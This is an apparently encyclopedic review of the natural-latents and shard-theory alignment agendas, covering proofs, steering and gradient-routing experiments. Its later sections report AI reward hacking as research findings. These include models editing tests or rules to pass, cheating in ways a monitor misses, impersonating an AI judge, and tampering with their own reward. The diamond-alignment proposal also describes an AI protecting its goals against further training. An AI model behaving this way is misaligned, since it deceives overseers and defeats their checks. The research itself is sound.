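In 2025 they devoted much of their effort to one theorem. They had been using two definitions of a natural latent. The definition above is the deterministic one, in which each observable nearly determines the latent. The older, stochastic definition requires only that each observable give nearly as much information about the latent as all the observables together.

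In an example that a reader gave and Wentworth and Lorell approved, a cold room fogs a mirror and gives a person goosebumps at about the same temperature. Someone who has seen the mirror learns almost nothing more about the temperature from the person's skin, and for someone who already knows the temperature, neither sign helps predict the other. The temperature is therefore a stochastic natural latent, but neither sign shows exactly how cold the room is. A coarser variable, whether the room is cold enough for fog and goosebumps, is a deterministic natural latent.

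Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that such a replacement always exists. If so, they could use the simpler deterministic theory without excluding the vaguer variables that realistic learners rely on. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof that any approximate stochastic natural latent implies a deterministic one of comparable quality. In May they offered another $500 for a stronger result, that any two variables have a "maximal" redundant summary, which contains nearly all the information in any other redundant summary. Proving this would also have won the April prize. One reader sketched what he thought was a counterexample to the stronger claim but did not work it out fully.

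Nobody won the first prize they offered. On 22 August 2025, after spending most of four months on the problem, they published their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. They closed the contest, planned to largely abandon stochastic latents, and expected nearly all their later work on natural latents to build on the result.

The proof relied on their earlier result, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. In the example, resampling means looking at the mirror and drawing a random temperature consistent with what it shows. The new "temperature" depends only on the mirror, so one of the two redundancy conditions holds exactly. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that the error on the other condition could grow at most ninefold.

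They measured error with the KL divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data from another. They first scaled all the errors down by replacing the latent, most of the time, with a constant that carries no information. They then used an approximation that requires the ratio between the two distributions' probabilities to be close to one. But the scaling shrinks probabilities without changing their ratios. If one distribution gives an outcome a 2% chance and the other gives it 1%, dividing both by a million makes the difference tiny, but the first is still twice the second.

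Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, recalled how they found the error. They had meant to try for the prize as an exercise, through a project at the research group Dovetail, but the proof appeared just before they started. They decided instead to work through the proof and improve its bound. They found the error after about 20 hours and spent several more days checking it.

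A numerical search first made them suspicious. In some of their examples the error grew more than tenfold, and one of them spent a full day looking for a bug in the code before doubting the theorem. They then repeated the calculation with software that handles the algebra exactly. They reported the result under *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* in October, and Wentworth and Lorell said that they had seen similar numerical examples but had taken them for rounding errors. Further examples showed that the error could grow by any factor, so replacing nine with a larger number would not make the theorem true.

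Wentworth and Lorell posted updates as they checked the objection, and soon gave it a more than 80% chance of being a fatal flaw in "a pretty big chunk of our theory". The objection did not affect the theorem about Alice and Bob, which uses the deterministic conditions from the start. But without the link between the two definitions, they could not say how often those conditions would apply to what real learners represent.

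On 31 October Lorell published a partial repair that measured error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the KL divergence. The KL divergence can become arbitrarily large when an outcome is likely under one distribution but almost impossible under the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it can never exceed one bit, and its square root satisfies the ordinary rules of distance. With this measure, no error after resampling exceeds five times the sum of the original errors. Lorell was not sure that it was the right measure, and nearly all of their earlier work had used the KL divergence.

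The original conjecture has since been proved. The August 2025 post now opens with a note that its proof was invalid and that a new one followed. Lorell announced the new proof on 11 August 2026, after about a month of experiments with AI language models, which wrote it in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that for any two observables with finitely many values, some deterministic latent has a total error at most 1,771 times that of the best stochastic latent. Another researcher had independently written out the conjecture in Lean and confirmed that the proof covered his version too. Readers, also using AI models, later reduced the factor to 96 and extended the result to any number of observables.

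A factor of 96 is still too large to be much use. In the example with ten flips per batch, the stochastic errors total about 0.12 bits, so the theorem guarantees a deterministic latent with a total error of at most about 11 bits. Ignoring the coin altogether gives an error of less than one bit. Lorell's experiments suggest that the true factor is around two, which would make the theorem useful, but nobody had proved it. The proof has also offered little insight so far. Lorell declined to write it out in prose because it was too ugly, and a reader who had worked hard on the problem doubted that it mattered much to the agenda compared with other work.

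Wentworth and Lorell handled the error well. They published a proof detailed enough for two newcomers to check and publicly accepted the correction within days. But this was the second time in three years that they had planned further work around a theorem whose proof then failed. The first was the 2022 result on Bayes nets. A working product might have exposed such an error sooner, but they didn't have one, so they depended on someone choosing to spend 20 hours on a proof.

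### Looking for the next foothold

At the end of 2025 Wentworth and Lorell wrote that the plan had changed little since 2023, but their daily work had changed more. In the 2025 update to *The Plan* they still called natural latents arguably the only rigorous foothold on the problem, but their main focus was now finding another one. This changed their method but not their foundational bet. They described the new work as very exploratory, gave no expected result or date, and did not mention the image editor, the fluid simulator or any new product.

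They described what natural latents leave out. In an electronic circuit, for example, the theory may identify the voltages that matter far away, but it specifies little about how to represent them or about the laws that relate them. It also can't fill in a small patch of the circuit given the voltages, because that first requires a realistic sample of the patch's boundary, which they don't know how to get. They would like to know, too, why engineers and scientists so often describe systems with boxes joined by lines, and whether every natural abstraction can take that form.

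One reader suggested that people draw such diagrams because they can't keep track of many interacting causes. Nobody draws one to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because the diagram would need too many arrows. If he is right, a more capable learner might describe the same system in a way that people could not follow.

Other readers thought the approach was too general. One, who had not followed the research closely since the summer of 2024, complained that it jumped from a few examples to a universal theory. He thought natural latents lumped together a particular tree and the category "tree", which linguists treat as quite different. Another agreed and compared the search for a formula for good concepts to the search for one for a strong economy. He guessed that thousands of people had contributed at least as much as Wentworth to the understanding of concepts. The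 first reader disputed that comparison and ranked Wentworth very highly as a philosopher of alignment, though he was unsure the mathematics was useful.

The second critic also objected to the last step of the plan, in which researchers rewrite an AI's internals so that it pursues a chosen target. He argued that a person's values are spread across habits, drives and principles, so no small edit could make someone devote 50 years to a single mathematical problem, because they would eventually ask why they were working on it. Another reader replied that people can easily plan for goals they don't hold, which suggests that the mechanism for planning is separate from the goals. The critic accepted this for tasks of about ten minutes but still doubted it for a lifetime, and even a complete theory of abstraction would not settle the disagreement.

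The time remaining is also unclear. At the end of 2024, Wentworth expected AI that can improve itself to be about ten years away if excitement over the new reasoning models was overblown, as he guessed it was, and two to three years away otherwise. On the shorter timeline, he thought people would have to hand much of alignment research to AI. The 2025 update gives no new estimate, and a reader who asked for one, suggesting about five years, got no public reply. The next annual update is due around December 2026.

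### Do different learners converge?

The 2025 update proposes to work on the problem in two ways. The first is to study physical systems, as the pair had mostly done so far. The second is to train networks of several designs on images or video and look for what they all represent and how they represent it. The second approach comes closer to testing convergence, but it was the one the pair understood least.

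Wentworth and Lorell believe there is already ample evidence for convergence. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the possible meanings before they hear it. Interpretability researchers find what appear to be human concepts inside networks. Engineers can sometimes graft part of one network onto another or merge two networks into one. A 2024 study by Huh and colleagues suggested that modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

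All of this evidence fits the hypothesis, but it also fits a weaker one, that similar learners trained on similar data end up with similar concepts. Babies share a brain design with the adults who teach them. Modern networks share training methods and often much of their data, and many learn from text and pictures that people made, which already reflect human concepts. If two networks started as copies of the same model, being able to merge them is even weaker evidence about the structure of the world.

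A similarity score between networks also does not show that they share a natural latent. To show that, researchers would have to identify a shared variable and check that it can be recovered from separate parts of a scene and that it accounts for what those parts have in common. They would then have to find it in learners with quite different designs. The 2025 paper explains why such a variable would survive translation, but the evidence it cites for convergence does not include this test.

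## Shard theory, 2022 to 2023: the claims and their first tests

Wentworth and Lorell study which concepts an AI will have, and shard theory is about which of them it will come to value. These are separate questions because a network can have a good concept of a diamond without wanting diamonds. Turner and Pope looked to people for evidence. AXRP, which interviewed Pope in June 2023, described the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with how people learn within a lifetime. The theory makes claims about networks trained by reinforcement, about people, and about how to align an AI, and some of these could be true even if others are false.

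### What reward does to a network

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives a number, the reward, when it does well. Textbooks say the system learns to maximise reward. Turner believed this even after a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning, but in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) he argued that this claim is usually wrong.

The update rule of a simple method called REINFORCE shows what he meant. When the network takes action a in situation s and receives reward R, its parameters θ change as follows:

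θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, and η is the step size, as in gradient descent. A positive reward makes the action more likely in similar situations, and a larger reward causes a larger change. The reward only scales the update, so the network can learn from it without representing it.

Turner's example is a robot whose trainer presses a reward button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot's network is responding to the trash at the time, so training strengthens something like "if there is trash ahead, grab it". The robot may later work out that it could press the button itself, but training has not made it care about the button. Pressing it would also train the robot to press the button instead of picking up trash, so a robot that cares about trash has a reason not to press it.

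Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean an agent that reliably chooses getting reward over doing the task when it can have only one. He expected trained agents to have some weaker values about reward, formed after their other values, but not to care about reward above all else.

Turner answered the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that it selects equally for whatever goes along with reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours an agent that seeks red objects as much as one that seeks reward. Evolution likewise selected people for passing on their genes, but did not make that their overriding aim.

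In a footnote that could count against this argument, Turner guessed that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. If pleasure is the brain's reward, a reward optimizer would make the same choice. Turner doubted that pleasure and reward are the same thing, but said he did not know how they are related.

He has also narrowed the claim. In the original essay he wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he withdrew this as untrue in general and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. In September 2023 he added that the essay is about "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust the agent's behaviour directly and do not plan with a learned model of the world. He had not tried to analyse reinforcement learning that starts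 from a pretrained language model, which is how developers now build most leading systems, so the essay's title is much broader than its argument.

### A baby and a juice pouch

Turner and Pope illustrate human learning with a baby who comes to like juice. The genome can build a simple circuit that releases reward when the tongue detects sugar, but the baby starts with no concept of juice. After drinking some and getting the reward, the baby is more likely to reach for a juice pouch the next time it sees one. This tendency, the juice shard, may at first be little more than a reflex set off by one kind of container.

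Meanwhile the baby is learning to predict its surroundings and acquires a concept of juice. The shard becomes linked to that concept and begins to influence the baby's plans, which Turner and Pope call "bidding". If thinking about juice has tended to produce plans that ended in juice, reinforcement makes the baby think about juice at useful moments. Playing with adults builds another shard, so the baby may turn from the juice to an interesting face and back. Competing shards would produce this behavior, which would look irrational in an agent with one fixed goal.

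Some shards become more strategic than others. An adult's shard for health may lead her to avoid the sweet shop, so her shard for sweets never becomes active there and gets no further reinforcement. Turner and Pope expect shards that shape a person's plans in this way to gradually gain control.

Shard theory assumes that the cortex starts out more or less random and learns by prediction and reinforcement. Turner argued that the genome can't directly make people afraid of death, because the concept of death forms in a different and unpredictable place in each brain. In his view, people must learn such values from simpler rewards.

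Critics pointed out that many values, including political attitudes, are partly heritable. Turner replied that mathematical ability is heritable too, although evolution probably never hardcoded it. Genes could change how fast a brain region learns or how its neurons first connect. That is plausible, but it means evidence of heritability does little to test the theory unless someone specifies which values genes can influence and how. Another critic thought most of the theory's true claims were already in the neuroscience literature under other names, and that its new claims were mostly confused.

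Turner's main reason to study people for alignment is that they are the only general intelligences known to have developed human-compatible values. A reader doubted that this would carry over to AI, arguing that people learn to cooperate because others of roughly equal power watch them and respond, whereas a powerful AI could deceive whoever supplies its rewards. Turner answered that the reinforcement matters, not the balance of power behind it, and that anyone who thinks training with human feedback must fail also has to explain why a similar process works in people. But the reader had already explained this by saying that people are not very good at deceiving each other.

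### A robot that wants diamonds

Turner turned the theory into an alignment proposal in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022). The aim is an AI that makes lots of diamonds, which avoids the complexity of human values but still tests whether training can instil a chosen goal. (In his story the AI also kills everyone, which does not count as a failure.) The training goes like this:

1. A large network learns to predict many kinds of data and then to imitate people, some of whom are fetching diamonds. If natural abstractions exist, the network should pick up the concept of a diamond.
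2. Trainers reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, a group of chairs or a shiny white object.
3. The tasks become harder, from walking to chess to real mazes, and each ends near a diamond.
4. The AI starts to understand its own training. Since it already wants diamonds, it takes care that further training doesn't change this.
5. Its shards settle their conflicts and agree on a stable set of goals in which diamonds dominate.

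The order is supposed to prevent deceptive alignment. The network learns to tell diamonds from sapphires before it knows that it is in training, so it can't fake the right behaviour. This makes early training crucial. A commenter doubted that the effects of early training would last in very large networks, where each update changes the parameters only slightly and many competing hypotheses may grow at once.

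Turner listed five open questions, including whether shard theory is broadly right, how to make sure a diamond shard forms, and whether it would survive as the AI came to understand itself. He said he would be surprised if the plan were unworkable and no easier than other approaches to alignment. He gave no numerical odds here or in the essay on reward. He used reinforcement learning in his story because he was more comfortable thinking about it, though he thought language models were a more likely route to general AI.

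Nate Soares replied within about a week in *Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* (2022). He argued that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent robot, and that training difficult enough to teach it to think would also reward other goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Turner answered that his harder tasks already required thinking, but agreed that other shards would form alongside the one for diamonds.

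Soares also expected the AI to value something near the target, such as glittering things or being close to a diamond. Turner called a badly formed diamond shard one of the main ways the plan could fail, but thought fairly simple changes to training would probably fix it.

Soares and Turner disagreed most about what happens when the AI reflects on its own values. Soares gave the example of someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger, but the person may side with the unease after thinking it over. Soares argued that an AI may likewise lose the shard that most often drives its behaviour when it reflects. Turner replied that an AI governed mainly by a diamond shard would reject any plan to adopt new goals that led to fewer diamonds. He thought a shard gets removed when it conflicts directly with other powerful ones, but admitted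 that the problem was still "a live and legit worry".

A commenter made Soares's point more precise by noting that a person may have an urge to eat ice cream whenever she sees it without believing that eating it is morally important. If an AI's planning grows out of shards for doing science or gaining power, those shards may determine which values it keeps, and it may treat its desire for diamonds as an urge to work around. Turner assumed in his reply that the diamond shard controls the AI's reflection, but neither he nor Soares had a theory of when it would.

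Soares also objected that MIRI's problem was to build an AI that makes as many diamonds as possible, not just some. Turner had never claimed to solve that problem. He thought MIRI had chosen a bad one, because he considered an agent devoted to maximising one simple quantity unnatural and extremely hard to produce.

### Chan's nine theses

Lawrence Chan, who reviewed natural abstractions a few months later, published an appraisal of shard theory in December 2022. He was not on the team and warned that he was probably misrepresenting some of its beliefs. The table gives his nine theses and his opinion of each.

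| Thesis | Chan's opinion |
|---|---|
| Agents consist of shards | Researchers should model agents in more detail, but shards may be the wrong unit |
| Shards mostly value concepts in the agent's model of the world | Capable agents do have such models |
| Shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped | The theory does not say what form bids take or how they combine |
| The reward function is a poor guide to what an agent pursues | It is still a decent first approximation in most cases |
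| Shards that plan ahead take control | Agents should become more goal-directed, but shards might merge instead |
| Values depend heavily on the order of experience and little on network design | The first half is partly right; the evidence on design conflicts |
| Trainers can reliably shape values through rewards | Possible in principle, probably hard in practice |
| Learning the wrong goal is not a separate problem for alignment | Treating it separately is still useful |
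| The theory describes human values well | He was no expert, but it did not match his own experience |

Chan argued that an agent trained on a few tasks might pursue anything that usually accompanies reward. As the tasks multiply, Chan reasoned, fewer of these things match the reward every time, so training increasingly favours an agent that pursues reward itself. Turner's essay had already conceded part of this, saying that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward more than any one skill. But he argued that training still favours agents that simply do the rewarded tasks.

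A reader suggested to Chan that developers would notice reward hacking, in which a system gets reward in unintended ways, and redesign the training to avoid it. Chan replied that developers would need a second measure to detect when training had gone wrong, and would then be selecting for agents that score well on both the reward and that measure.

The alignment strategy depends most on the claim that reward can shape values. Chan's evidence against this claim resembled the evidence against convergence. Small networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned to do the same arithmetic task with different sets of frequencies. If chance matters that much for arithmetic, it might matter for values too, though he considered this an open empirical question. Another critic asked how developers could know in advance that the details of training don't matter, even if that turns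 out to be true. Turner agreed that these details needed much more work, and had proposed studying them in video games and simulated robots.

Chan's most basic complaint was that nobody had defined a shard precisely or given a procedure for finding one in a network. He couldn't even identify shards in himself. A defender had written under the first overview of the theory that it does rule things out, because "a shard made me do it" can't explain just any behaviour. A shard should become active in situations like those in which it was reinforced. But without a measure of how similar two situations are, almost any behaviour can be made to fit the theory afterwards. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* (2023) argued instead that shard theory is a collection of related claims and that asking what it predicts as a whole is confused.

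Chan still praised the team's ambition and said they had made real progress in a few months. He recommended a formal definition, even a toy one, and experiments on small networks.

### A mouse that wants cheese

Turner's team soon ran an experiment of the kind Chan had suggested, using a network that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to steer a mouse through mazes. The network had 15 convolutional layers, which process an image patch by patch, and its input was a 64-by-64-pixel image of the maze from above. The mouse started at the bottom left and earned a reward of 10 for reaching the cheese. During training the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 area at the top right, so going to the cheese and going to the top right led to much the same place.

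The researchers then put the cheese elsewhere. In many mazes this created a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top right. An agent with a single goal should pick the same kind of destination every time. Shard theory suggests that the network might have learned both goals, with the layout of the maze determining which one it follows.

Before publishing their results, Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer asked readers in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023) to assign probabilities to the possible findings, and promised to report the findings whatever they were. One question was whether the researchers could easily send the mouse to a range of chosen squares, in at least 75% of mazes, by editing a small share of the network's activations. In two detailed replies, one reader gave a 75% chance that this was impossible,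 and the other gave 7%.

The second reader refused to estimate the probability that the team would "conclude" that the network combined one policy for cheese with another for the corner, and wrote "conclude what you want". The objection was fair because the question asked what the researchers would decide, and they had no definition of a separate policy to limit their answer.

The team reported that the network pursued several goals depending on context. They found eleven channels, or grids of activations, that tracked the position of the cheese, and they could partly control where the mouse went by editing these channels. In some mazes, changing one activation in one channel was enough to draw the mouse towards a new square.

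A separate statistical analysis, which the team described as non-rigorous, gave weak evidence that straight-line distance to the cheese slightly affected the mouse's behavior, even after allowing for the number of steps needed to reach it. The mouse can't walk through walls, so an efficient planner should ignore straight-line distance, but a learned rule of thumb might use it.

Turner wrote that his team had looked for shards "and (I think) found them". He said he would not have tried the project or its edits without shard theory, but had not yet worked out how much credit to give the theory. He thought a careful answer would depend on the predictions he had recorded beforehand.

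The behaviour itself only modestly supports the theory. Both readers had predicted that the mouse would go for nearby cheese and otherwise head for the top right, and they reasoned from the training set-up and the network's design without needing shards, though one of them had talked to the team about its results and might have been influenced. Turner had also written in October 2022 that videos from a paper on goal misgeneralization (agents learning the wrong goal) gave weak to moderate evidence for shard theory. The maze network came from research on the same phenomenon, so it was a favourable test case.

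It is also unclear what the edits changed. The second reader had distinguished between changing the network's goal and changing where it perceives the cheese, and gave only about a 12% chance that anyone could do the first without harming its ability to solve mazes. A mouse that sees cheese in the wrong place will go there even if its goals haven't changed. The eleven channels may therefore be part of the network's perception of the cheese rather than part of a cheese shard that uses that perception.

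Another reader expected that once systems reached human-level ability, if not earlier, treating them as planners with a goal would predict their behaviour better than treating them as collections of competing shards. A commenter asked whether the results would hold for DreamerV3, a system that learns a model of its environment and uses it to choose actions. Turner's team could not answer that by studying the maze network. They also did not test whether trainers can choose an agent's values, because someone else had already trained the network.

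The experiment did give the team a new technique, activation steering. The researchers recorded the network's activations in a maze with and without cheese, and found that subtracting the difference while the network ran made the mouse largely ignore the cheese. They soon tried the technique on language models.

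## Shard theory since 2023: the move to steering and training methods

Turner stopped trying to win the argument for shard theory before the maze study began. He explained in October 2024 that AI was moving quickly, that he wanted to have a concrete effect on it, and that he was worn out from arguing on the forum LessWrong. Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had also persuaded him that arguing online achieves little. Turner recalls Critch advising him to do something others did not know how to do, and to mention shard theory when they asked how he had done it.

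This was a pivot of method. Turner still believed that reinforcement builds shards, but most of his later research does not test that belief.

### Steering with a pair of prompts

A language model processes text in layers, and between layers it holds a long list of activations for each word or piece of a word. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, changed those numbers directly. They ran a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracted one set of activations from the other at a chosen layer. When the model later processed a user's prompt, they added the difference at the same layer and let it carry on:

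h_new = h + c · (h₊ − h₋)

Here h is the model's activations on the user's prompt, h₊ and h₋ are its activations on the contrasting prompts, and c sets the strength. The method needs only two examples and no training. Given the words "I hate you because", the model normally continued with an insult, but with the "Love" minus "Hate" vector added, it continued with a compliment on the person's beauty.

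The main tests used GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. The vector also improved the model's predictions of sentences about weddings and hardly affected its predictions of other text. A later version of the paper added tests on newer models, where the gains were smaller. Steering lowered the average toxicity score of Llama 3's output from 0.114 to 0.108. For OPT, which is older than Llama 3, the score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, but the text became noticeably less fluent.

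In January 2023, Turner gave a 60% chance that the idea would be a big deal for language models, though he had seen it work only on a few mazes. Dozens of follow-up papers appeared over the next two years, so this was a good forecast. Its success is weaker evidence for shard theory, because developing the technique does not require believing in shards. Another group independently developed a similar method in 2023, and an earlier group had already found steering vectors by gradient descent.

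### The result on Gemini

By November 2023 Turner was working at Google DeepMind, where he and Mark Kurzeja tried to make Gemini 1.5 more truthful. They trained a steering vector on 256 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, instead of computing the vector by subtracting the model's activations on one prompt from those on another. They compared it with putting the same questions and answers in the prompt, and with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute. Google updated the model partway through the project.

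| Method | Score before the update | Score after the update |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | about 75% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 79% | 95% |
| Steering vector | about 91% | 93% |
| LoRA | about 92% | at least 95% |

On this test, steering worked as well as before, but the updated model had become much better at learning from examples in its prompt, so there was no longer a reason to use steering. A group inside Google that had strongly preferred the steered model now strongly preferred one with written instructions. On a second test, accuracy rose from 25% to 56%, but the gain turned out to come from reversed answer labels. Turner and Kurzeja also concluded that TruthfulQA was a poor test of truthfulness and described the result as "largely negative".

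Turner's account deserves considerable trust because he had more reason than almost anyone to want steering to succeed. Other evidence supports it. On AxBench, a large benchmark for steering methods, prompting and fine-tuning consistently outperformed steering. Braun (2026) found that steering works on average, but its effects vary widely between inputs and it is unreliable for many behaviours. It is more reliable when the training examples all produce similar differences in activations, which developers can check in advance.

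This does not count against shard theory, which never predicted that adding a vector would beat a good prompt. But Critch had advised earning credit for the theory with results nobody else could get, and steering did not produce such results for controlling the most capable models.

### Choosing where a network learns

The next technique came from a project that Turner supervised at MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the trainer decide which examples change which part of the network. In its simplest form, the update for a region r on an example z is

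θ_r ← θ_r − η · m_r(z) · ∇_r L(z)

where m_r(z) is 1 if the region may learn from the example and 0 if it may not. If trainers send everything about a dangerous subject to one region, they can delete that region afterwards. Turner (2024) gave an example in a talk: developers might want a model that helps with machine-learning research but does not think much about how to game the people using it.

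One of the experiments used a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The trainers wanted the agent to go to the diamond, but they could see which object it reached only if that object's square was under oversight. The agent could tell which squares were under oversight. A simple reward scheme gave −1 for reaching a ghost that the trainers could see and +1 for reaching the diamond or an unseen ghost. Agents trained this way learned to avoid ghosts under oversight and to seek nearby ghosts that were not under oversight.

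Cloud and colleagues used a network with a diamond module and a ghost module. When the trainers saw the agent reach a diamond or a ghost, only the matching module learned. After unobserved episodes, the whole network learned as usual. The researchers then switched off the ghost module. With 5% of squares under oversight, the agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with six times as much oversight.

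Surprisingly few labels are enough. Cloud and colleagues suggest that once the ghost module has learned to reach ghosts, it also handles the unobserved cases, so training does little to teach the rest of the network the same thing. They call this absorption.

They found a similar effect in a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to a small part of the network and deleted that part after training. Then they briefly retrained the model on ordinary text and tried to restore the lost knowledge with two examples of hazardous biology text. The model's loss on such text remained 0.182 above the original level, compared with 0.032 for ordinary text, and the gap was nearly as large when they excluded the 20 words from the measurement. However, before the retraining, deleting the region had damaged the model's predictions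 of ordinary text even more than its predictions of hazardous biology text.

The two modules in the grid look a lot like shards, since each pushes the agent towards one kind of thing, but the trainers designed them. Shard theory predicts which shards ordinary training will produce, whereas gradient routing is meant to make that prediction matter less by imposing a structure from the start. Cloud and colleagues also warn that the grid is a narrow test and that the method works only if the agent still behaves sensibly with a module missing.

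### Training methods in 2025 and 2026

The last DeepMind project for which Turner has given dates ran until September 2025. It dealt with models that agree with a user's mistaken opinion, or that answer a dangerous request when it is presented as part of a story. These models usually respond well to the plain prompt, without the opinion or the story. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) therefore used the model's own behaviour on the plain prompt as the training target for the altered one.

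They compared two ways of doing this. An existing method trains the model to write the same answer to both prompts. Their new method trains it to have nearly the same activations on the text that the two prompts share at the end. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, copying activations from the plain prompt into the altered one at every layer raised how often the model resisted the user's wrong suggestion from 49% to 86%. Copying them at one layer raised it to 65%.

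The two methods reduced agreement with users about equally, but training on answers worked better against jailbreaks. As with steering on Gemini, working on the model's internals was no better overall than the simpler alternative.

The newest paper, *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), gives a stronger case for intervening inside the network. Turner, now at the research organisation FAR AI, is a co-author. The team used gradient routing against reward hacking. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on an arithmetic game in which it has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The model writes a solution and also copies out the test that checks it, so it can cheat by changing the test. An automatic monitor detected tests changed to pass everything but missed the other kinds of cheating.

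When Ward and colleagues penalised the cheating that the monitor caught, the model stopped cheating in that way but learned to delete the rule against reusing numbers, which it did on about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor might have thought the model was honest.

Their own method adds two sets of new neurons to the model. Attempts the monitor flags can change only the "forget" set, while other attempts change both. The reward stays the same, so the model gains nothing by hiding its cheating from the monitor. Before the researchers removed the forget set, the model used fake tests on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards it almost never cheated in any way, and its honest success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training. When they removed the same neurons from a model trained without routing, it still cheated about 22% of the time.

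The researchers had built the monitor's blind spot themselves and had first fine-tuned the model so that it cheated on 4.7% of attempts. It is not yet known how well the method works when a frontier model invents new ways to cheat. Still, the result is some of the best support so far for shard theory's practical hypothesis, that trainers can shape what a model learns from reinforcement. It also fits Turner's 2022 account, in which reward changes a network, because the method controls where those changes happen.

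### Pope and the case for optimism

Quintin Pope, by contrast, was applying language-processing techniques to biological data as a doctoral student at Oregon State University when AXRP interviewed him in June 2023. Later that year he and Nora Belrose published "AI is easy to control", an essay that put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

Much of their argument rests on the fact that developers can inspect every weight in a network and adjust all of them by gradient descent, while nobody can read or edit a person's brain in detail. Belrose added in a later comment, speaking only for herself, that the argument does not require future systems to resemble language models. She thought that even developers who could only write prompts would be better placed than someone trying to influence a person, because they could run many controlled experiments.

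In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) was much more pessimistic. He pointed out that a person can have a secret desire for years without acting on it, and that the brain doesn't necessarily overwrite it. This example is awkward for a founder of shard theory, because the theory took people as its best evidence about what reinforcement does. If an AI learns as people do, it might also keep a hidden aim.

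*Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* accepted that access to the weights is a reason for hope, but saw a huge gap between having the weights and understanding them. A commenter under *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* objected that today's methods might look excellent in a world where every AI smarter than people behaves well until it gets tasks that people can hardly oversee. Another comment in the exchange agreed that aligned systems might help to align their successors, but said that an estimate below 1% needs a concrete plan and an argument that it would work.

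### What the authors now say about the theory

Turner gave his clearest verdict in October 2024, writing that he thinks shard theory is "broadly correct", though he also listed shortcomings. He said that he and Pope had never got far into the interesting parts because they underestimated how much work it would take to explain the basic intuitions. He wished he had set out his claims as a list of propositions, which would have made them easier to criticise and his own mistakes easier to notice. He would have preferred the name "shard frame" because the word "theory" had confused people. He also found it harder to say what a chatbot's shards would be than to identify shards in a person or in the maze network.

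Turner was blunter about why he stopped in a comment to a critic. He had become "stuck and burned out" before getting past the introductory material, and theoretical progress had come to seem less important while he had not confirmed that real systems develop several context-dependent goals. The critic had complained that shard theory is not a hypothesis, just a new name for the common view that networks are collections of rules of thumb. Turner replied that people who hold this view usually have shallow statistical rules in mind, whereas he was interested in how intelligence grows out of rules that build on one another.

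So Turner has stopped researching shard theory itself but still believes in it. He mentors *Team Shard*, a MATS group that lists steering vectors and gradient routing as its achievements and invites applicants who enjoy theory to help formalise shard theory. In 2024 he still hoped to supervise that work. A formal definition was also the first thing Lawrence Chan had asked for in 2022. *Definitive confirmation of shard theory* was an April Fools' joke, and nobody on the original team seems to have seriously declared the theory confirmed.

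Pope appears to have given no comparable verdict. His essay with Belrose is about the risk from AI and is not a judgement on shard theory.

### Do trained models want reward?

*Reward is not the optimization target* made the agenda's most testable claim, that agents trained by reinforcement will not come to care about reward above everything else. Since then, reward hacking has become common in leading models. According to Ward and colleagues, models trained against an AI judge have learned to cheat too subtly for the judge to detect, and to impersonate the judge. Readers have asked Turner whether this proves him wrong.

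He answers that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. In specification gaming, a model finds an unintended way to score well, for example by writing the expected answers to a test into its code. In reward optimization, in his 2022 sense, a model pursues the score itself more than the finished task. Turner says that almost everything people have observed is specification gaming. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a version of Claude towards tampering with its own reward function. The model tampered with it in only 8 of about 33,000 trials.

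One of Ward and colleagues' smaller experiments shows why a model can game its reward without wanting reward. They trained a model of 135 million parameters to answer simple questions and gave it a small bonus for words such as "actually" and "indeed". When they penalised the bonus words their monitor could detect, the model learned to say "indeed" every time, because the monitor missed that word. A model this small is very unlikely to have been thinking about its monitor. Reinforcement made the one unpenalised word more common, as the update rule in Turner's essay implies.

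On this reading, a model that cheats on coding tests has something like a shard for passing tests. Turner, commenting as TurnTrout on a study of reward hacking, granted that the models optimise for things like getting tests to pass. He objected to the study's comparison with people who cheat for money, because those people wanted money from the start, whereas reward at first only changes a model.

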